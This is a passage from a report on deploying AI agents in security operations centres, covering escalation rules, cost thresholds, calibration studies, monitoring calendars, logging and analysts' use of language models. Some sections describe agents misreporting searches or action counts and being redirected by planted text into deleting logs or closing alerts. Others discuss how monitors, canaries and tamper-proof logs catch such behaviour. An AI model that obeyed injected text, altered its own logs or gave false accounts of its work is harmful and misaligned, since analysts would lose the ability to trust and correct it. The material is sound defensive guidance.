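| Disable an executive's account | Approvals and negotiations stop | Fairly high, since executives travel and share access with assistants | The lock, yes; a missed deadline, no | An analyst, after phoning the executive |
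| Shut down a payment server | Customers cannot pay | Moderate | The shutdown, yes; lost sales, no | The server's owner or a deputy on call |
| Delete logs | Investigators lose evidence | High, since a genuine need is rare | Only if a separate copy exists | A person who did not make the request |

The same command, such as blocking an address, can be routine for one target and serious for another, so the permission has to specify the targets as well as the action.

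Deleting logs needs the strictest treatment. The agencies advise organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it, and to run agents in areas of the network from which they cannot write to logs. Keeping the logs for another day rarely does any harm, and the request is also evidence of a possible intrusion, since an intruder may want to delete logs to hide.

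For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, which helps only if the agents look at different evidence. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person's approval.

### One escalation, minute by minute

The agencies do not specify who should receive an escalated case or how long that person has to answer. The following example illustrates one reasonable path. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a payment server starts sending data to an address it has never contacted before. The agent investigates for five minutes, estimates a 60% chance of an attack and proposes shutting the server down.

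The agent escalates because the server is on the approval list, and it would have to do so even if it were 99% sure.

At 2:15 the case goes to the night analyst by phone, because a ticket could sit in a queue until Monday. The case includes the proposed action, the log entries behind it, the searches that found nothing, and what will happen if the analyst approves or refuses. Two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, described a similar requirement at the RSAC security conference. According to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), their AI assistants had to support every claim with specific evidence, under the slogan "no citations, no trust". Links to the original log entries also help an analyst spot a summary that merely repeats what an attacker wrote.

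The analyst has ten minutes to check the evidence and pass the case to the server owner's deputy, who can approve the shutdown. If the analyst doesn't respond by 2:25, the system calls the deputy directly, and the deputy has another ten minutes. Both limits expire within 25 minutes of the first suspicious connection, just under the 29 minutes that the average criminal intruder takes to reach a second machine. If a SOC allowed each person half an hour, the process would usually finish too late.

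If nobody has answered by 2:35, the agent needs a default that the company chose beforehand. For a payment server, silence should never count as approval. The agent could take a smaller step that the owner has approved in advance, such as blocking the server's connection to the new address while payments continue, and keep calling down the list. For a request to delete logs, the default is refusal. A company with no night staff has to pay for on-call cover or rely on these smaller steps, since "stop and escalate" achieves nothing if nobody is there to answer.

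The path also needs an emergency stop in case the agent is the problem. The agencies want people to be able to monitor an agent live and interrupt it during a task. Any analyst on shift should be able to cancel the agent's queued actions and withdraw its credentials, using a system the agent does not control. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has locked 40 accounts, they stay locked until someone works through them, so the SOC needs a list of those accounts that it can get without the agent's help.

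Finally, someone has to notify the outsiders affected by the attack or the response. If the deputy approves the shutdown, the company's payment processor needs to know that the failed transactions are deliberate, and customers need another way to pay. A named person should have the contact details and the authority to send the notices, which an AI tool can draft. If an attack exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives a company 72 hours after discovering the breach to inform the authorities.

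### Triggers that don't rely on the model's confidence

The rule that an uncertain agent should stop works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, an agent was 95% confident that seven logins to one account within three minutes were an attack. The logins were harmless, and the pattern was consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

Asking the same model to check its work doesn't solve this. Two of the five standard designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested included a review stage. In one, the review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In the other, it corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Most of the changes in the first design came without new evidence, so the model was reading the same records differently.

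A SOC can avoid some of this by using triggers it can check from outside the model. The simplest is the value of the asset. The SOC keeps a list of critical servers and privileged accounts and sends every case that involves them to a person. Text in an email can't change the list. The list needs upkeep, though, and it won't catch an intruder who starts on an ordinary laptop.

A tripped guardrail is another good reason to send a case to a person. If an agent investigating a phishing email tries to delete a log, a permission limit will block the deletion, but the attempt suggests that something in the email has redirected the agent. The SOC should pause the whole case, since the agent may try something else next. The agencies recommend reviewing cases first where a guardrail has tripped or a person has refused an action, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

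When sources disagree, the case often needs local knowledge. The São Paulo address may be on the company's VPN list while the employee's phone is still connected to the office network in Hamburg. More searching may not explain this, but calling the employee probably will.

AI tools can also disagree about an alert, and a SOC could escalate any alert that at least one of them flags. In the results from Tsegai and colleagues, the best of five designs missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. Escalating every alert that any of the five flagged would have caught 199 of them and missed only 11.6%. It would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, or 14% of all the harmless ones, and required all five designs to investigate every alert. At that false-alarm rate, a SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day, five of them real attacks, would send analysts about 140 harmless alerts a day.

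Empty searches are a warning sign that is easier to check. One design, which chose each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when it found some. Across the five designs, 1,148 of the 6,235 investigations ended in a dismissal after finding no records, and 211 of those dismissed a real attack. Escalating all 1,148 would have recovered about a third of the missed attacks.

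New types of case should also go to a person, at least at first. These include alerts from a rule the SOC wrote last week, or from software that is new to the tool's data. A model can be wrong with high confidence on such cases because nothing in its past data resembles them. The SOC can define "new" without using the model, for example as any alert type with fewer than 50 reviewed cases.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

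An approval list treats every case of the same type alike, although some are far more urgent than others. A cost rule weighs each case separately. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. If the agent acts at once, it does harm only when there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful action. If it waits, the company pays for the review and, when the attack is real, for the damage done in the meantime. The agent should act without waiting if

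(1 − p) × cost of wrongful action < p × cost of delay + cost of review.

In this example with illustrative figures, the agent's proposed action has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct, and a review costs $50. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, and delaying a correct isolation costs $20,000. The expected cost of acting immediately is 0.4 × $200 = $80, and the expected cost of escalating is 0.6 × $20,000 + $50 = $12,050, so the agent should isolate the laptop. For a payment server, a wrongful shutdown costs $500,000 and delaying a correct one costs $100,000. The expected costs are then $200,000 for acting and $60,050 for escalating, so the agent should escalate.

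Rearranging the formula gives the value of p at which the two choices cost the same:

p = (cost of wrongful action − cost of review) / (cost of wrongful action + cost of delay).

The break-even point is about 0.7% for the laptop and 83% for the server. If 1 alert in 200 is a real attack (p = 0.5%), an alert only slightly more suspicious than average would justify cutting an employee off. The laptop's figure is this low because the $20,000 cost of delay assumes a slow review. If an analyst answers within five minutes and the delay costs only $200, the break-even point rises to 37.5%. A SOC could therefore reasonably let the agent isolate laptops by itself at night and require approval during the day.

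Slow reviews are more worrying in the server case. If nobody will look at it until Monday and the delay would cost $1 million, the right side becomes $600,050 and the agent should shut the server down. A company that doesn't want this outcome needs someone on call, or a smaller step that the agent can take in the meantime, which the rule leaves out because it compares only two options.

It also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses one in ten genuine shutdowns, and each refusal lets the attacker do $5 million of damage. The expected cost of escalating the server case then rises from $60,050 to $354,050, which is more than the $200,000 expected cost of acting without asking.

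Closing an alert needs a separate calculation, because the alternative to a review is doing nothing. The agent should close the alert alone only if p × the cost of a missed attack is less than the cost of a review, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack. If a missed attack costs $100,000 and a review $50, p must be below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The agent would need evidence that the alert is at least ten times less likely than average to be an attack. An overloaded SOC can't be this strict with every alert. Reviewing one alert there leaves another unread, so the real cost of a review is well above the analyst's wages.

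### When the probability is wrong

The cost rule needs a p that matches reality. A tool's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the alerts it rates as 60% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on whether language models are calibrated as mixed, and points out that calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative. If 1 alert in 200 is an attack, a tool that answers "0.5%" every time is calibrated but useless for triage, because it gives attacks and false alarms the same score.

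According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), the confidence scores of detection systems are usually miscalibrated and don't reflect the consequences of a decision, so a SOC should correct them before setting thresholds. If only 60% of past alerts with a score of 0.9 were real attacks, the SOC can treat 0.9 as 0.6. This works for common alert types, but rare types have too few confirmed attacks to calculate a correction.

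Skipping the correction can be expensive. With a stated p of 0.9, the expected cost for the payment server is $50,000 if the agent shuts it down and $90,050 if it asks first, so the agent shuts it down. If the true p is 0.6, the shutdown has an expected cost of $200,000, about $140,000 more than asking.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a general version of this for a simpler rule, in which a wrong action costs more than a review and delay has no cost. The best policy is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − cost of review / cost of error. Any consistent overconfidence or underconfidence shifts the threshold the agent actually applies, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. But leaving out delay matters a great deal in security. For the laptop, their threshold would be 1 − 50/200 = 75%, so an agent that was 60% sure would wait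 for approval while the intruder moved on.

The researchers also tested eight language models on predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, with moral dilemmas as an extra check. To see how cautious each model was, they told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether it acted or escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Based on the researchers' fitted line, Llama 3.3 70B would escalate more than half its cases even at 100% accuracy. When the models had to estimate accuracy themselves, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

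These differences are a strong reason for designers to set the approval rules. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and let the model decide when to escalate could see far fewer escalations without changing any policy. Averages can also hide how badly a model misjudges its own accuracy on particular kinds of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

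Instructions improved the models' choices to some extent. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training raised another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually too high, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the same cost ratio. A SOC facing a new kind of attack would not have that figure. None of the tasks involved security, and all had fixed, known costs.

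Attackers make the problem worse because they can influence p deliberately. The intruder in São Paulo planted the note about an authorised test to lower it. Someone who wants to stop a company from taking payments could plant signs of a break-in on the server to push p above 83%, and under the cost rule the agent would then shut the server down. American Banker reports that Gupta and Mittal advise treating support tickets, system logs and pasted text as untrusted. A SOC that follows this advice would not let an agent lower p based on text that an outsider could have written.

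Fixed approval lists therefore remain necessary for actions that could do great harm, but they can be expensive. If the attack on the payment server is 95% certain and the estimate is sound, acting at once has an expected cost of $25,000 and asking costs $95,050, so the list costs the company about $70,000. This is reasonable insurance against a manipulated shutdown that costs $500,000, especially if a deputy answers quickly. The cost rule is more useful for choosing what goes on the list, and for actions such as isolating laptops, where a wrong estimate does little damage.

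Under Gupta and Mittal's "no gate, no action" policy, an analyst must approve every response, and the assistant can only read data until then. They said that letting the AI make decisions or act on alerts created new incidents, though American Banker's report doesn't include a count. Their policy is safer for a company whose analysts answer promptly than for one where nobody reads the queue at night.

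### Teaching a system when to defer

A newer approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to recognise which cases it should hand over to a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 weeks in a security operations centre that received about 400 alerts an hour. Its one analyst had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews, which took from one minute for a harmless alert to four and a half minutes for a critical one.

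Four classifiers rated the severity of each alert. A fixed-rule system accepted a rating when at least three of the four agreed and otherwise deferred the alert to an analyst. An adaptive system learned from the analyst's corrections which ratings were likely to be wrong. On one public dataset, 97.7% of the adaptive system's critical ratings were correct, compared with 86.4% under the fixed rule. As the adaptive system learned, its deferrals fell from 16 an hour early in the simulation to 10 an hour near the end.

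On the second dataset the reported improvement is even larger, from 60% to 100%, but the 100% covers only the alerts that the adaptive system processed before the analyst's time ran out. These were 10% of all alerts and 63% of those rated critical. The rest kept their original ratings, which were correct for 62.4% of the critical class. Including them lowers the 100% to about 86%. This is still a large gain, and much of it came from using the analyst's time on severe alerts, whereas the fixed rule used more of it on harmless ones.

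The simulated analyst always gave the dataset's correct answer, which no real analyst could do. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that a human error would enter the store of validated alerts and could affect later decisions. The same risk applies to tools such as the machine-learning system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025), which can automate analysts' decisions to escalate an alert or judge it benign. If analysts routinely dismiss one kind of attack, a system that learns from them may do so too.

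Tsegai and colleagues changed how a language model investigates alerts. In their system, AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficient search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best standard design, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That share is high mainly because 18% of the test alerts were attacks. AIDA escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, five of them attacks, would send its analysts about 17 cases a day.

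The fall in missed attacks more likely comes from how the first agent gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat an empty search as a gap to fill, than from the debate between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. The challenge and the final decision mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. The main test was also narrow, since 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed one of the two alerts in which an attacker was gaining higher privileges, which is usually far more serious than a scan.

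In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other because its search returned only the original alert, and all three agents accepted that incomplete evidence. AIDA must reach a verdict by the third round, even if evidence is still missing. A SOC could instead send cases that are still unresolved at that point to an analyst.

Any such system depends on analysts having time for the cases it sends them. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) warns that an attacker can redirect cases to a less reliable decision-maker or overload one. In a SOC, an attacker could overload analysts by triggering hundreds of doubtful alerts before the real intrusion. Sorting cases by asset value instead of arrival time would at least keep those involving the payment server near the top of the queue.

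## How does review continue once the tool is in use?

Approval rules send doubtful and dangerous cases to a person, but nobody sees the alerts that the agent closes with confidence. A tool that was accurate when it was promoted can also become less accurate as attackers, software and the company change.

Official advice supports continued monitoring but doesn't specify how often to do it. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies calls for continuous monitoring and "regular" security tests, without setting an interval. *Monitor*, part of a standard for agents that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issued to government bodies in June 2026, requires continuous monitoring but also sets no interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with over 250 participants in 2025, where one participant asked,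 "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right frequency is still an open question.

### A review calendar

The calendar below is for an agent that closes alerts and locks ordinary accounts by itself. Most of the checks come from published guidance, but the intervals, people and triggers are a reasoned example. A SOC should review more often if the agent could do serious harm between reviews. A red team is a group of testers who attack their own organisation's systems with permission.

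| When | Check | Who does it | Record it leaves | Result that triggers demotion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Tool calls, failed searches, permission changes, odd behaviour | Analyst on shift, with automatic alarms | System logs and alarm history | An action outside the agent's permission, or a gap in the logs | Published check; example trigger |
| Daily | Actions that analysts overrode or guardrails blocked | Senior analyst | A cause for each case | The same unexplained attempt twice in a week | Published check; example interval and trigger |
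| Weekly | A sample of alerts the agent closed, plus planted attacks | Analysts who did not handle those alerts | The alerts, how the SOC chose them, and the verdicts | One real attack among the closed alerts | Reasoned example |
| Monthly | Error rates and drift for each alert type | SOC manager | Figures compared with those at promotion | A figure outside its limit with no harmless explanation | Published check; example interval and trigger |
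| Quarterly | Permissions and red-team tests | Owners of the affected systems; testers from outside the SOC | Permissions kept and removed; test report | A test attack that gets past an approval or a block | Published check; example interval and trigger |
| After a change of model, prompt or tool | Past cases again, then a small live trial | An engineer who did not make the change; the accountable owner signs | Old and new results side by side | An attack type that only the old version caught | Published check; example trigger |

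Software has to do most of the live monitoring, since no analyst can read every search an agent makes. TechTarget's *How to build AI security guardrails without blocking innovation* recommends logging all of an agent's actions and correlating them in the SIEM. The SOC can then write rules that raise alerts about the agent, as it does for employees. But an agent that triages the SIEM's alerts would be triaging alerts about itself, so those alerts need to reach a person by a separate route.

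Failed searches should also trigger an alarm. DTA lists error messages from failed tool calls among the things to monitor. In a SOC, a broken connection to a log source can look like a search that found nothing, which makes it more likely that a real attack is dismissed.

The daily review covers cases that already show a conflict between the agent and a person or a rule, which is why the six agencies put them first. The senior analyst should write down the cause of each, because different causes need different responses. If the agent tried to delete a log, the company may be under attack if planted text caused it, but the agent itself is the problem if there was no such text. Three US agencies, including NIST, made the same distinction in their October 2026 advice on incidents with agents. Their term for an agent's own departure from its task excludes actions caused by prompt injection, according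 to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Each quarter, the system owners compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used. If an agent was allowed to reset passwords for one project in spring and hasn't done so since, it should lose that permission. The red team might also edit the browser description of a test login to include an instruction to close the alert, then see whether the agent obeys and whether anyone notices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October advice also covers testing the monitors and placing "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. In a SOC, a fake password file would work as a canary, since the agent has no reason to open it.

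If the daily review covers 12 cases and the weekly sample covers 200 alerts, at five minutes each, the two take about 24 hours a week. That is more than half of one analyst's working time, and the SOC should subtract it from the time the tool saves.

### What to log, and who can change the log

Suppose the German manufacturer learns in March that someone in Brazil has been reading an employee's mail since January. To find out why the agent closed the alert, investigators need its inputs, including the exact text of the browser description, and every tool call with its result. They also need the action it took, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and a record of any approval that shows who gave it, when, and what they saw.

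Rerunning the case cannot replace these records because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions. Each record also provides information that the others don't. Investigators need the search results to tell whether the mail log showed nothing suspicious or was offline that morning, and the version numbers to work out which other alerts the same faulty version closed.

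The log should also separate the agent's work from people's. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging the traffic of AI systems separately, so that investigators can quickly see whether a person or an AI started an event. This doesn't work if the agent uses an analyst's account, because the log then records its actions as the analyst's.

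The six agencies acknowledge that complete logs are large and often repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. The logs may also contain personal data, and legal duties may determine how long the company has to keep them. A SOC could keep full records of closed alerts and actions for a long period, but only summaries of routine lookups.

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs. A SOC can do this by placing a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records each call before passing it on, and sends the record to a store that accepts new entries but no edits. The agent has no password for that store. Some tools may take actions that the gateway does not record, so the SOC also needs the records that those tools and the affected systems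 keep.

These system records also let reviewers check the agent's reports on its own work. A language model writes those reports and can describe a search that never took place. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. For example, the agent might report 41 account locks in a week when the identity system, which controls logins, shows 43. The agent's summary may be wrong, or someone else may be using its credentials. If the identity system shows only 40, one account reported as locked is still open to the intruder.

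The agent's stated reasons are harder to check, since no other system records them. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, monitoring a model's written reasoning shows "promising early signs" but needs more study. For now, reviewers should compare the verdict with the original log entries, even when the agent's explanation is convincing.

### How many closed alerts to check

The joint guidance recommends audits by people but gives no sample size, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the agent closes 10,000 alerts in a week, 10 of which are real attacks, and an analyst checks 200 of the closed alerts at random, or 2%. Each attack has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is only about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

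To raise that chance to 95%, analysts would have to review about 2,600 alerts. At five minutes each, this would take about 217 hours, a week's work for more than five people. Yet an agent that wrongly closes alerts for ten real attacks a week is doing badly. If 1 in 200 of the week's alerts is an attack, the SOC sees about 50 attacks, and the agent misses a fifth of them.

After 13 weeks, the analysts will have checked 2,600 alerts and have a 93% chance of having found at least one attack, but by then the agent will have closed the alerts for 130 attacks. Random sampling is therefore too slow to catch intruders in time, though it can give a rough estimate of the error rate. If the analysts find no attack in the whole quarter, the 3/n bound is still about 12 attacks per 10,000 closed alerts, which does not rule out ten missed attacks a week.

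Under the calendar, one real attack in the sample triggers demotion. An agent that wrongly closes alerts for ten real attacks a week would run for five or six weeks on average before one of them appeared in the sample. A much better agent, which wrongly closes one a week, has a 2% chance of demotion each week, or about one demotion a year. That rate seems acceptable. When analysts do find an attack, they should also search earlier closed alerts for similar cases, because the agent has probably made the same type of mistake before.

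All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they overlook one in five, the 18% falls to 15%.

#### Choosing the riskiest alerts

A SOC can improve its chances of finding a missed attack by focusing its checks on alerts that are more likely to have been closed by mistake, such as those closed after an empty search or involving privileged accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closed alerts are of these kinds and contain six of the ten attacks. If analysts check 150 of these and 50 of the other 9,000, their chance of finding at least one attack rises from 18% to 63%, with no extra work.

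The improvement depends on the SOC guessing correctly where the mistakes are. If all ten attacks were among the other 9,000 alerts, the chance would fall to about 5%, well below that of a random sample. An attacker who learns the selection rule would try to make their alerts fall in that larger group, so part of the sample must always be random.

A risk-weighted sample also exaggerates the error rate. On average it would contain about 0.9 attacks, which scales up to 46 in 10,000 when the true number is 10. Analysts can correct this by weighting each attack they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. An attack found in the risky group counts as about 7, because they checked 150 of 1,000. One found in the other group counts as 180, so a single discovery there raises the estimate sharply.

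#### Planting attacks

Planted attacks measure the miss rate directly, and nobody has to search for them. If the agent misses a fifth of all attacks, ten planted attacks have an 89% chance of exposing at least one miss, while the 200 reviews have an 18% chance.

But planted cases, like the tests before promotion, cover only attacks that the testers thought of. The results can therefore be too favourable, especially if engineers adjust the agent until it passes the same tests. It helps to write new tests each month and to base some of them on attacks that other companies have reported. Testers can also add a few planted attacks to the weekly sample to measure how often the human reviewers miss them. The SOC must label all planted cases in a record that neither the agent nor the reviewers can read, and make sure that a planted attack doesn't lead to a real shutdown.

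### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could check all 10,000 closed alerts. The six agencies recommend letting redundant agents check each other's outputs, and combining human review with automated log analysis. The workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues had not settled how to divide the work between people and AI reviewers.

Suppose a second model misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it flags eight of the ten attacks and about 200 harmless alerts. Analysts then review roughly as many alerts as with the random sample, but can expect eight attacks among them instead of 0.2.

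The two models' mistakes are probably correlated, however. The ten attacks have already fooled one language model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Both may also read the same planted note or search the same incomplete logs. If the second model caught only three of the ten, it would still be far more productive than the random sample. But the other seven would then have two approvals, which might make an analyst even less inclined to question them.

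The results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest how large this overlap can be. Their five standard designs missed a little over half of the attacks on average. If their misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed the same attack only about 5% of the time, but they did so 11.6% of the time. The five designs ran on the same model, so two different models may share fewer misses, although some attacks are harder to recognise with any model.

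A second AI reviewer is worth having if it uses a different model, reads the original system records and doesn't see the first AI's verdict. Analysts should keep randomly sampling the alerts that both models closed, since nothing else will reveal the mistakes they share. The second AI also needs its own logs and should be checked again whenever its version changes. It should have no power to act, because it reads the same attacker-written text as the first.

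### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in a tool's data or behaviour that makes its earlier test results less reliable. Measuring it directly requires the correct answers for recent alerts, which are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. A SOC can instead monitor figures it can calculate from all its alerts, such as the share the agent closes, and investigate when they change.

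For example, suppose an agent was closing 90% of a SOC's 600 monthly impossible-traveller alerts, or 540, when it was promoted. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 7 alerts, the square root of 600 × 0.9 × 0.1. A limit of three standard deviations would flag any month with fewer than 518 or more than 562 closures. If the agent closes 575, the SOC manager should find out why. The company may have opened an office in Brazil, or attackers may have found wording that gets the agent to close their alerts. The closure rate would be the same in both cases, so an analyst has to read some of the extra closed alerts.

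Reviewers should compare each month's figures with those at promotion, not with the previous month's. If an agent closes three more alerts each month than the month before, no monthly change is large enough to raise an alarm, but the agent passes the fixed limit in the eighth month. Reviewers should also interpret a falling override rate with care, because it can mean that the agent has improved or that analysts have stopped checking.

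An agent's instructions and memory can also drift. The six agencies recommend comparing its active goals with an approved version before it acts, and DTA adds checks for stale or poisoned memory. For example, an agent may have stored in January that the São Paulo address belongs to the company's VPN. If the company gave up that server in June, every later login from that address will look harmless to the agent. Memory entries of this kind should have an expiry date.

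### How the official guidance compares

The joint guidance has the most detailed advice on monitoring and applies to agents in any organisation. It lists 14 practices under monitoring and auditing, from logging privilege changes to testing for goal drift, but doesn't rank them. A SOC with three analysts can't start with all 14. Records the agent can't alter should come first, because the other checks depend on them.

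DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* uses stronger wording for a narrower audience. It says government agencies "must" monitor agents continuously, but it introduces its 13 specific measures with "may include", which leaves each agency to decide what monitoring means. It also describes its whole text as best-practice guidance. Agencies "should" have a control tower, a central layer that shows which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with the rules. One suggested task for the control tower is to ensure that each agent uses the best available model for its performance, cost and quality. A SOC that automated this task would change models without the fresh review that a change requires.

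NIST's two texts are less settled. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers AI in every sector. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and warns that the data behind AI systems can change significantly and unexpectedly. Version 1.0 is still current while NIST revises it. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but these deletions will not affect how a SOC monitors its agents.

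The cyber profile is closer to a SOC's needs because it treats AI that does security work as a separate area and ranks its recommendations from 1 to 3. Here, Megas and colleagues recommend monitoring agents "for continued effectiveness over time" and watching for unexpected file writes or calls to other systems, but they don't explain how to measure effectiveness. The profile is also only a preliminary draft from December 2025. Comments closed in January 2026, and in November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A company can use the draft as a checklist but should be wary of copying its wording into a vendor contract.

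In the US, NIST plans to examine how logging should adapt to AI incidents and may update its log-management guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In their October advice, the three US agencies say that before restarting an agent after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitors, the logging and the shutdown mechanism all work. They wrote this rule mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents, but a SOC could adopt it now.

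## Do these tools help security teams, and do people catch their mistakes?

Approval rules, weekly samples and quarterly tests all rely on an analyst to notice when the tool is wrong. Analysts may fail to notice, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They can also trust the tool too little, and an analyst who rejects its good advice or repeats all of its work by hand gains nothing from it.

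Researchers have watched analysts use AI in working SOCs and have a fairly clear idea of which kinds of help analysts accept. They know much less about how many AI errors analysts catch, because in live work the researchers often don't know the right answer either.

### What analysts use AI for

When analysts can choose how to use a language model, they mostly ask it to explain things and improve their writing. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of queries, the analyst wanted help with a command, usually to find out what it did. In another 22%, the analyst wanted help with wording ("make this better"), and 11% concerned code or search patterns. Most exchanges were short, and of the 532 that went beyond a single query,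 75% ended after two or three.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use GPT-4 to interpret evidence and make the decisions themselves. However, the analysts had little chance to let it judge alerts, because it had no connection to eSentire's systems and company rules kept them from sharing confidential data with it. The researchers also studied the analysts' questions without grading GPT-4's answers, so we don't know how often it explained a command wrongly or whether the analysts noticed.

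Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the tool only lightly. But daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, mostly from returning users, who probably found the tool worth their time.

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 had similar preferences. Almost all of them found language models useful for summarising reports on new threats, and many used them to understand unfamiliar systems. One had to read a log from a wireless network controller they had never used, so they gave the model the manual and then the log. Another practitioner's SOC built a tool to analyse more than 300 phishing emails that had got past its spam filters, and was pleasantly surprised by the results.

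Most interviewees rejected the models for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Many blamed their own organisations more than the models, because the SOC had not connected the tool to the data it needed. An analyst who had tried AI triage found the models too generic for the systems the SOC's customers ran. These are the opinions of people interested enough in language models to volunteer for a long interview, but they come from 17 organisations, whereas the eSentire records come from one.

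### Fourteen months inside a university SOC

The most detailed evidence on an AI agent in daily use comes from the SOC of a large university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts during a study of about 14 months. They helped to build an agent, called the Companion, around the work they were doing. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week.

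For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the managers considered experienced and who had worked there for at least six months. Six of them used it on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026. A ticket is the record of an alert, which the analyst closes by filing a report.

The Companion follows the same steps as an analyst at this SOC. It checks whether outside services consider a suspicious address malicious, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, works out which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The Companion has read-only access, so a failed run wastes an investigation but can't lock anyone's account. This puts it at stage 3 of the six-stage scheme, read-only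 advice. It runs on the university's own hardware, which keeps names and internal addresses inside the network.

Analysts kept more of the Companion's research than of its judgement. They reused some or all of its text on 98 tickets (91%), agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). Most drafts went into the final report almost unchanged, and analysts tended to rewrite the ones they disliked from scratch. On the 34 tickets where they removed the recommended action, they usually kept nearly everything else.

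The verdicts compare as follows.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Most of the disagreement concerns tickets that the Companion left undecided and the analyst closed as harmless. In 15 of those 26 tickets, the alert was about a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a service on a private computer reachable from the internet. These connections look odd in isolation but are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common they were, but the Companion had no tool for looking that up. A SOC could add this fact to the agent's instructions, but the agent might then also dismiss alerts about an intruder who uses the same kind of tunnel.

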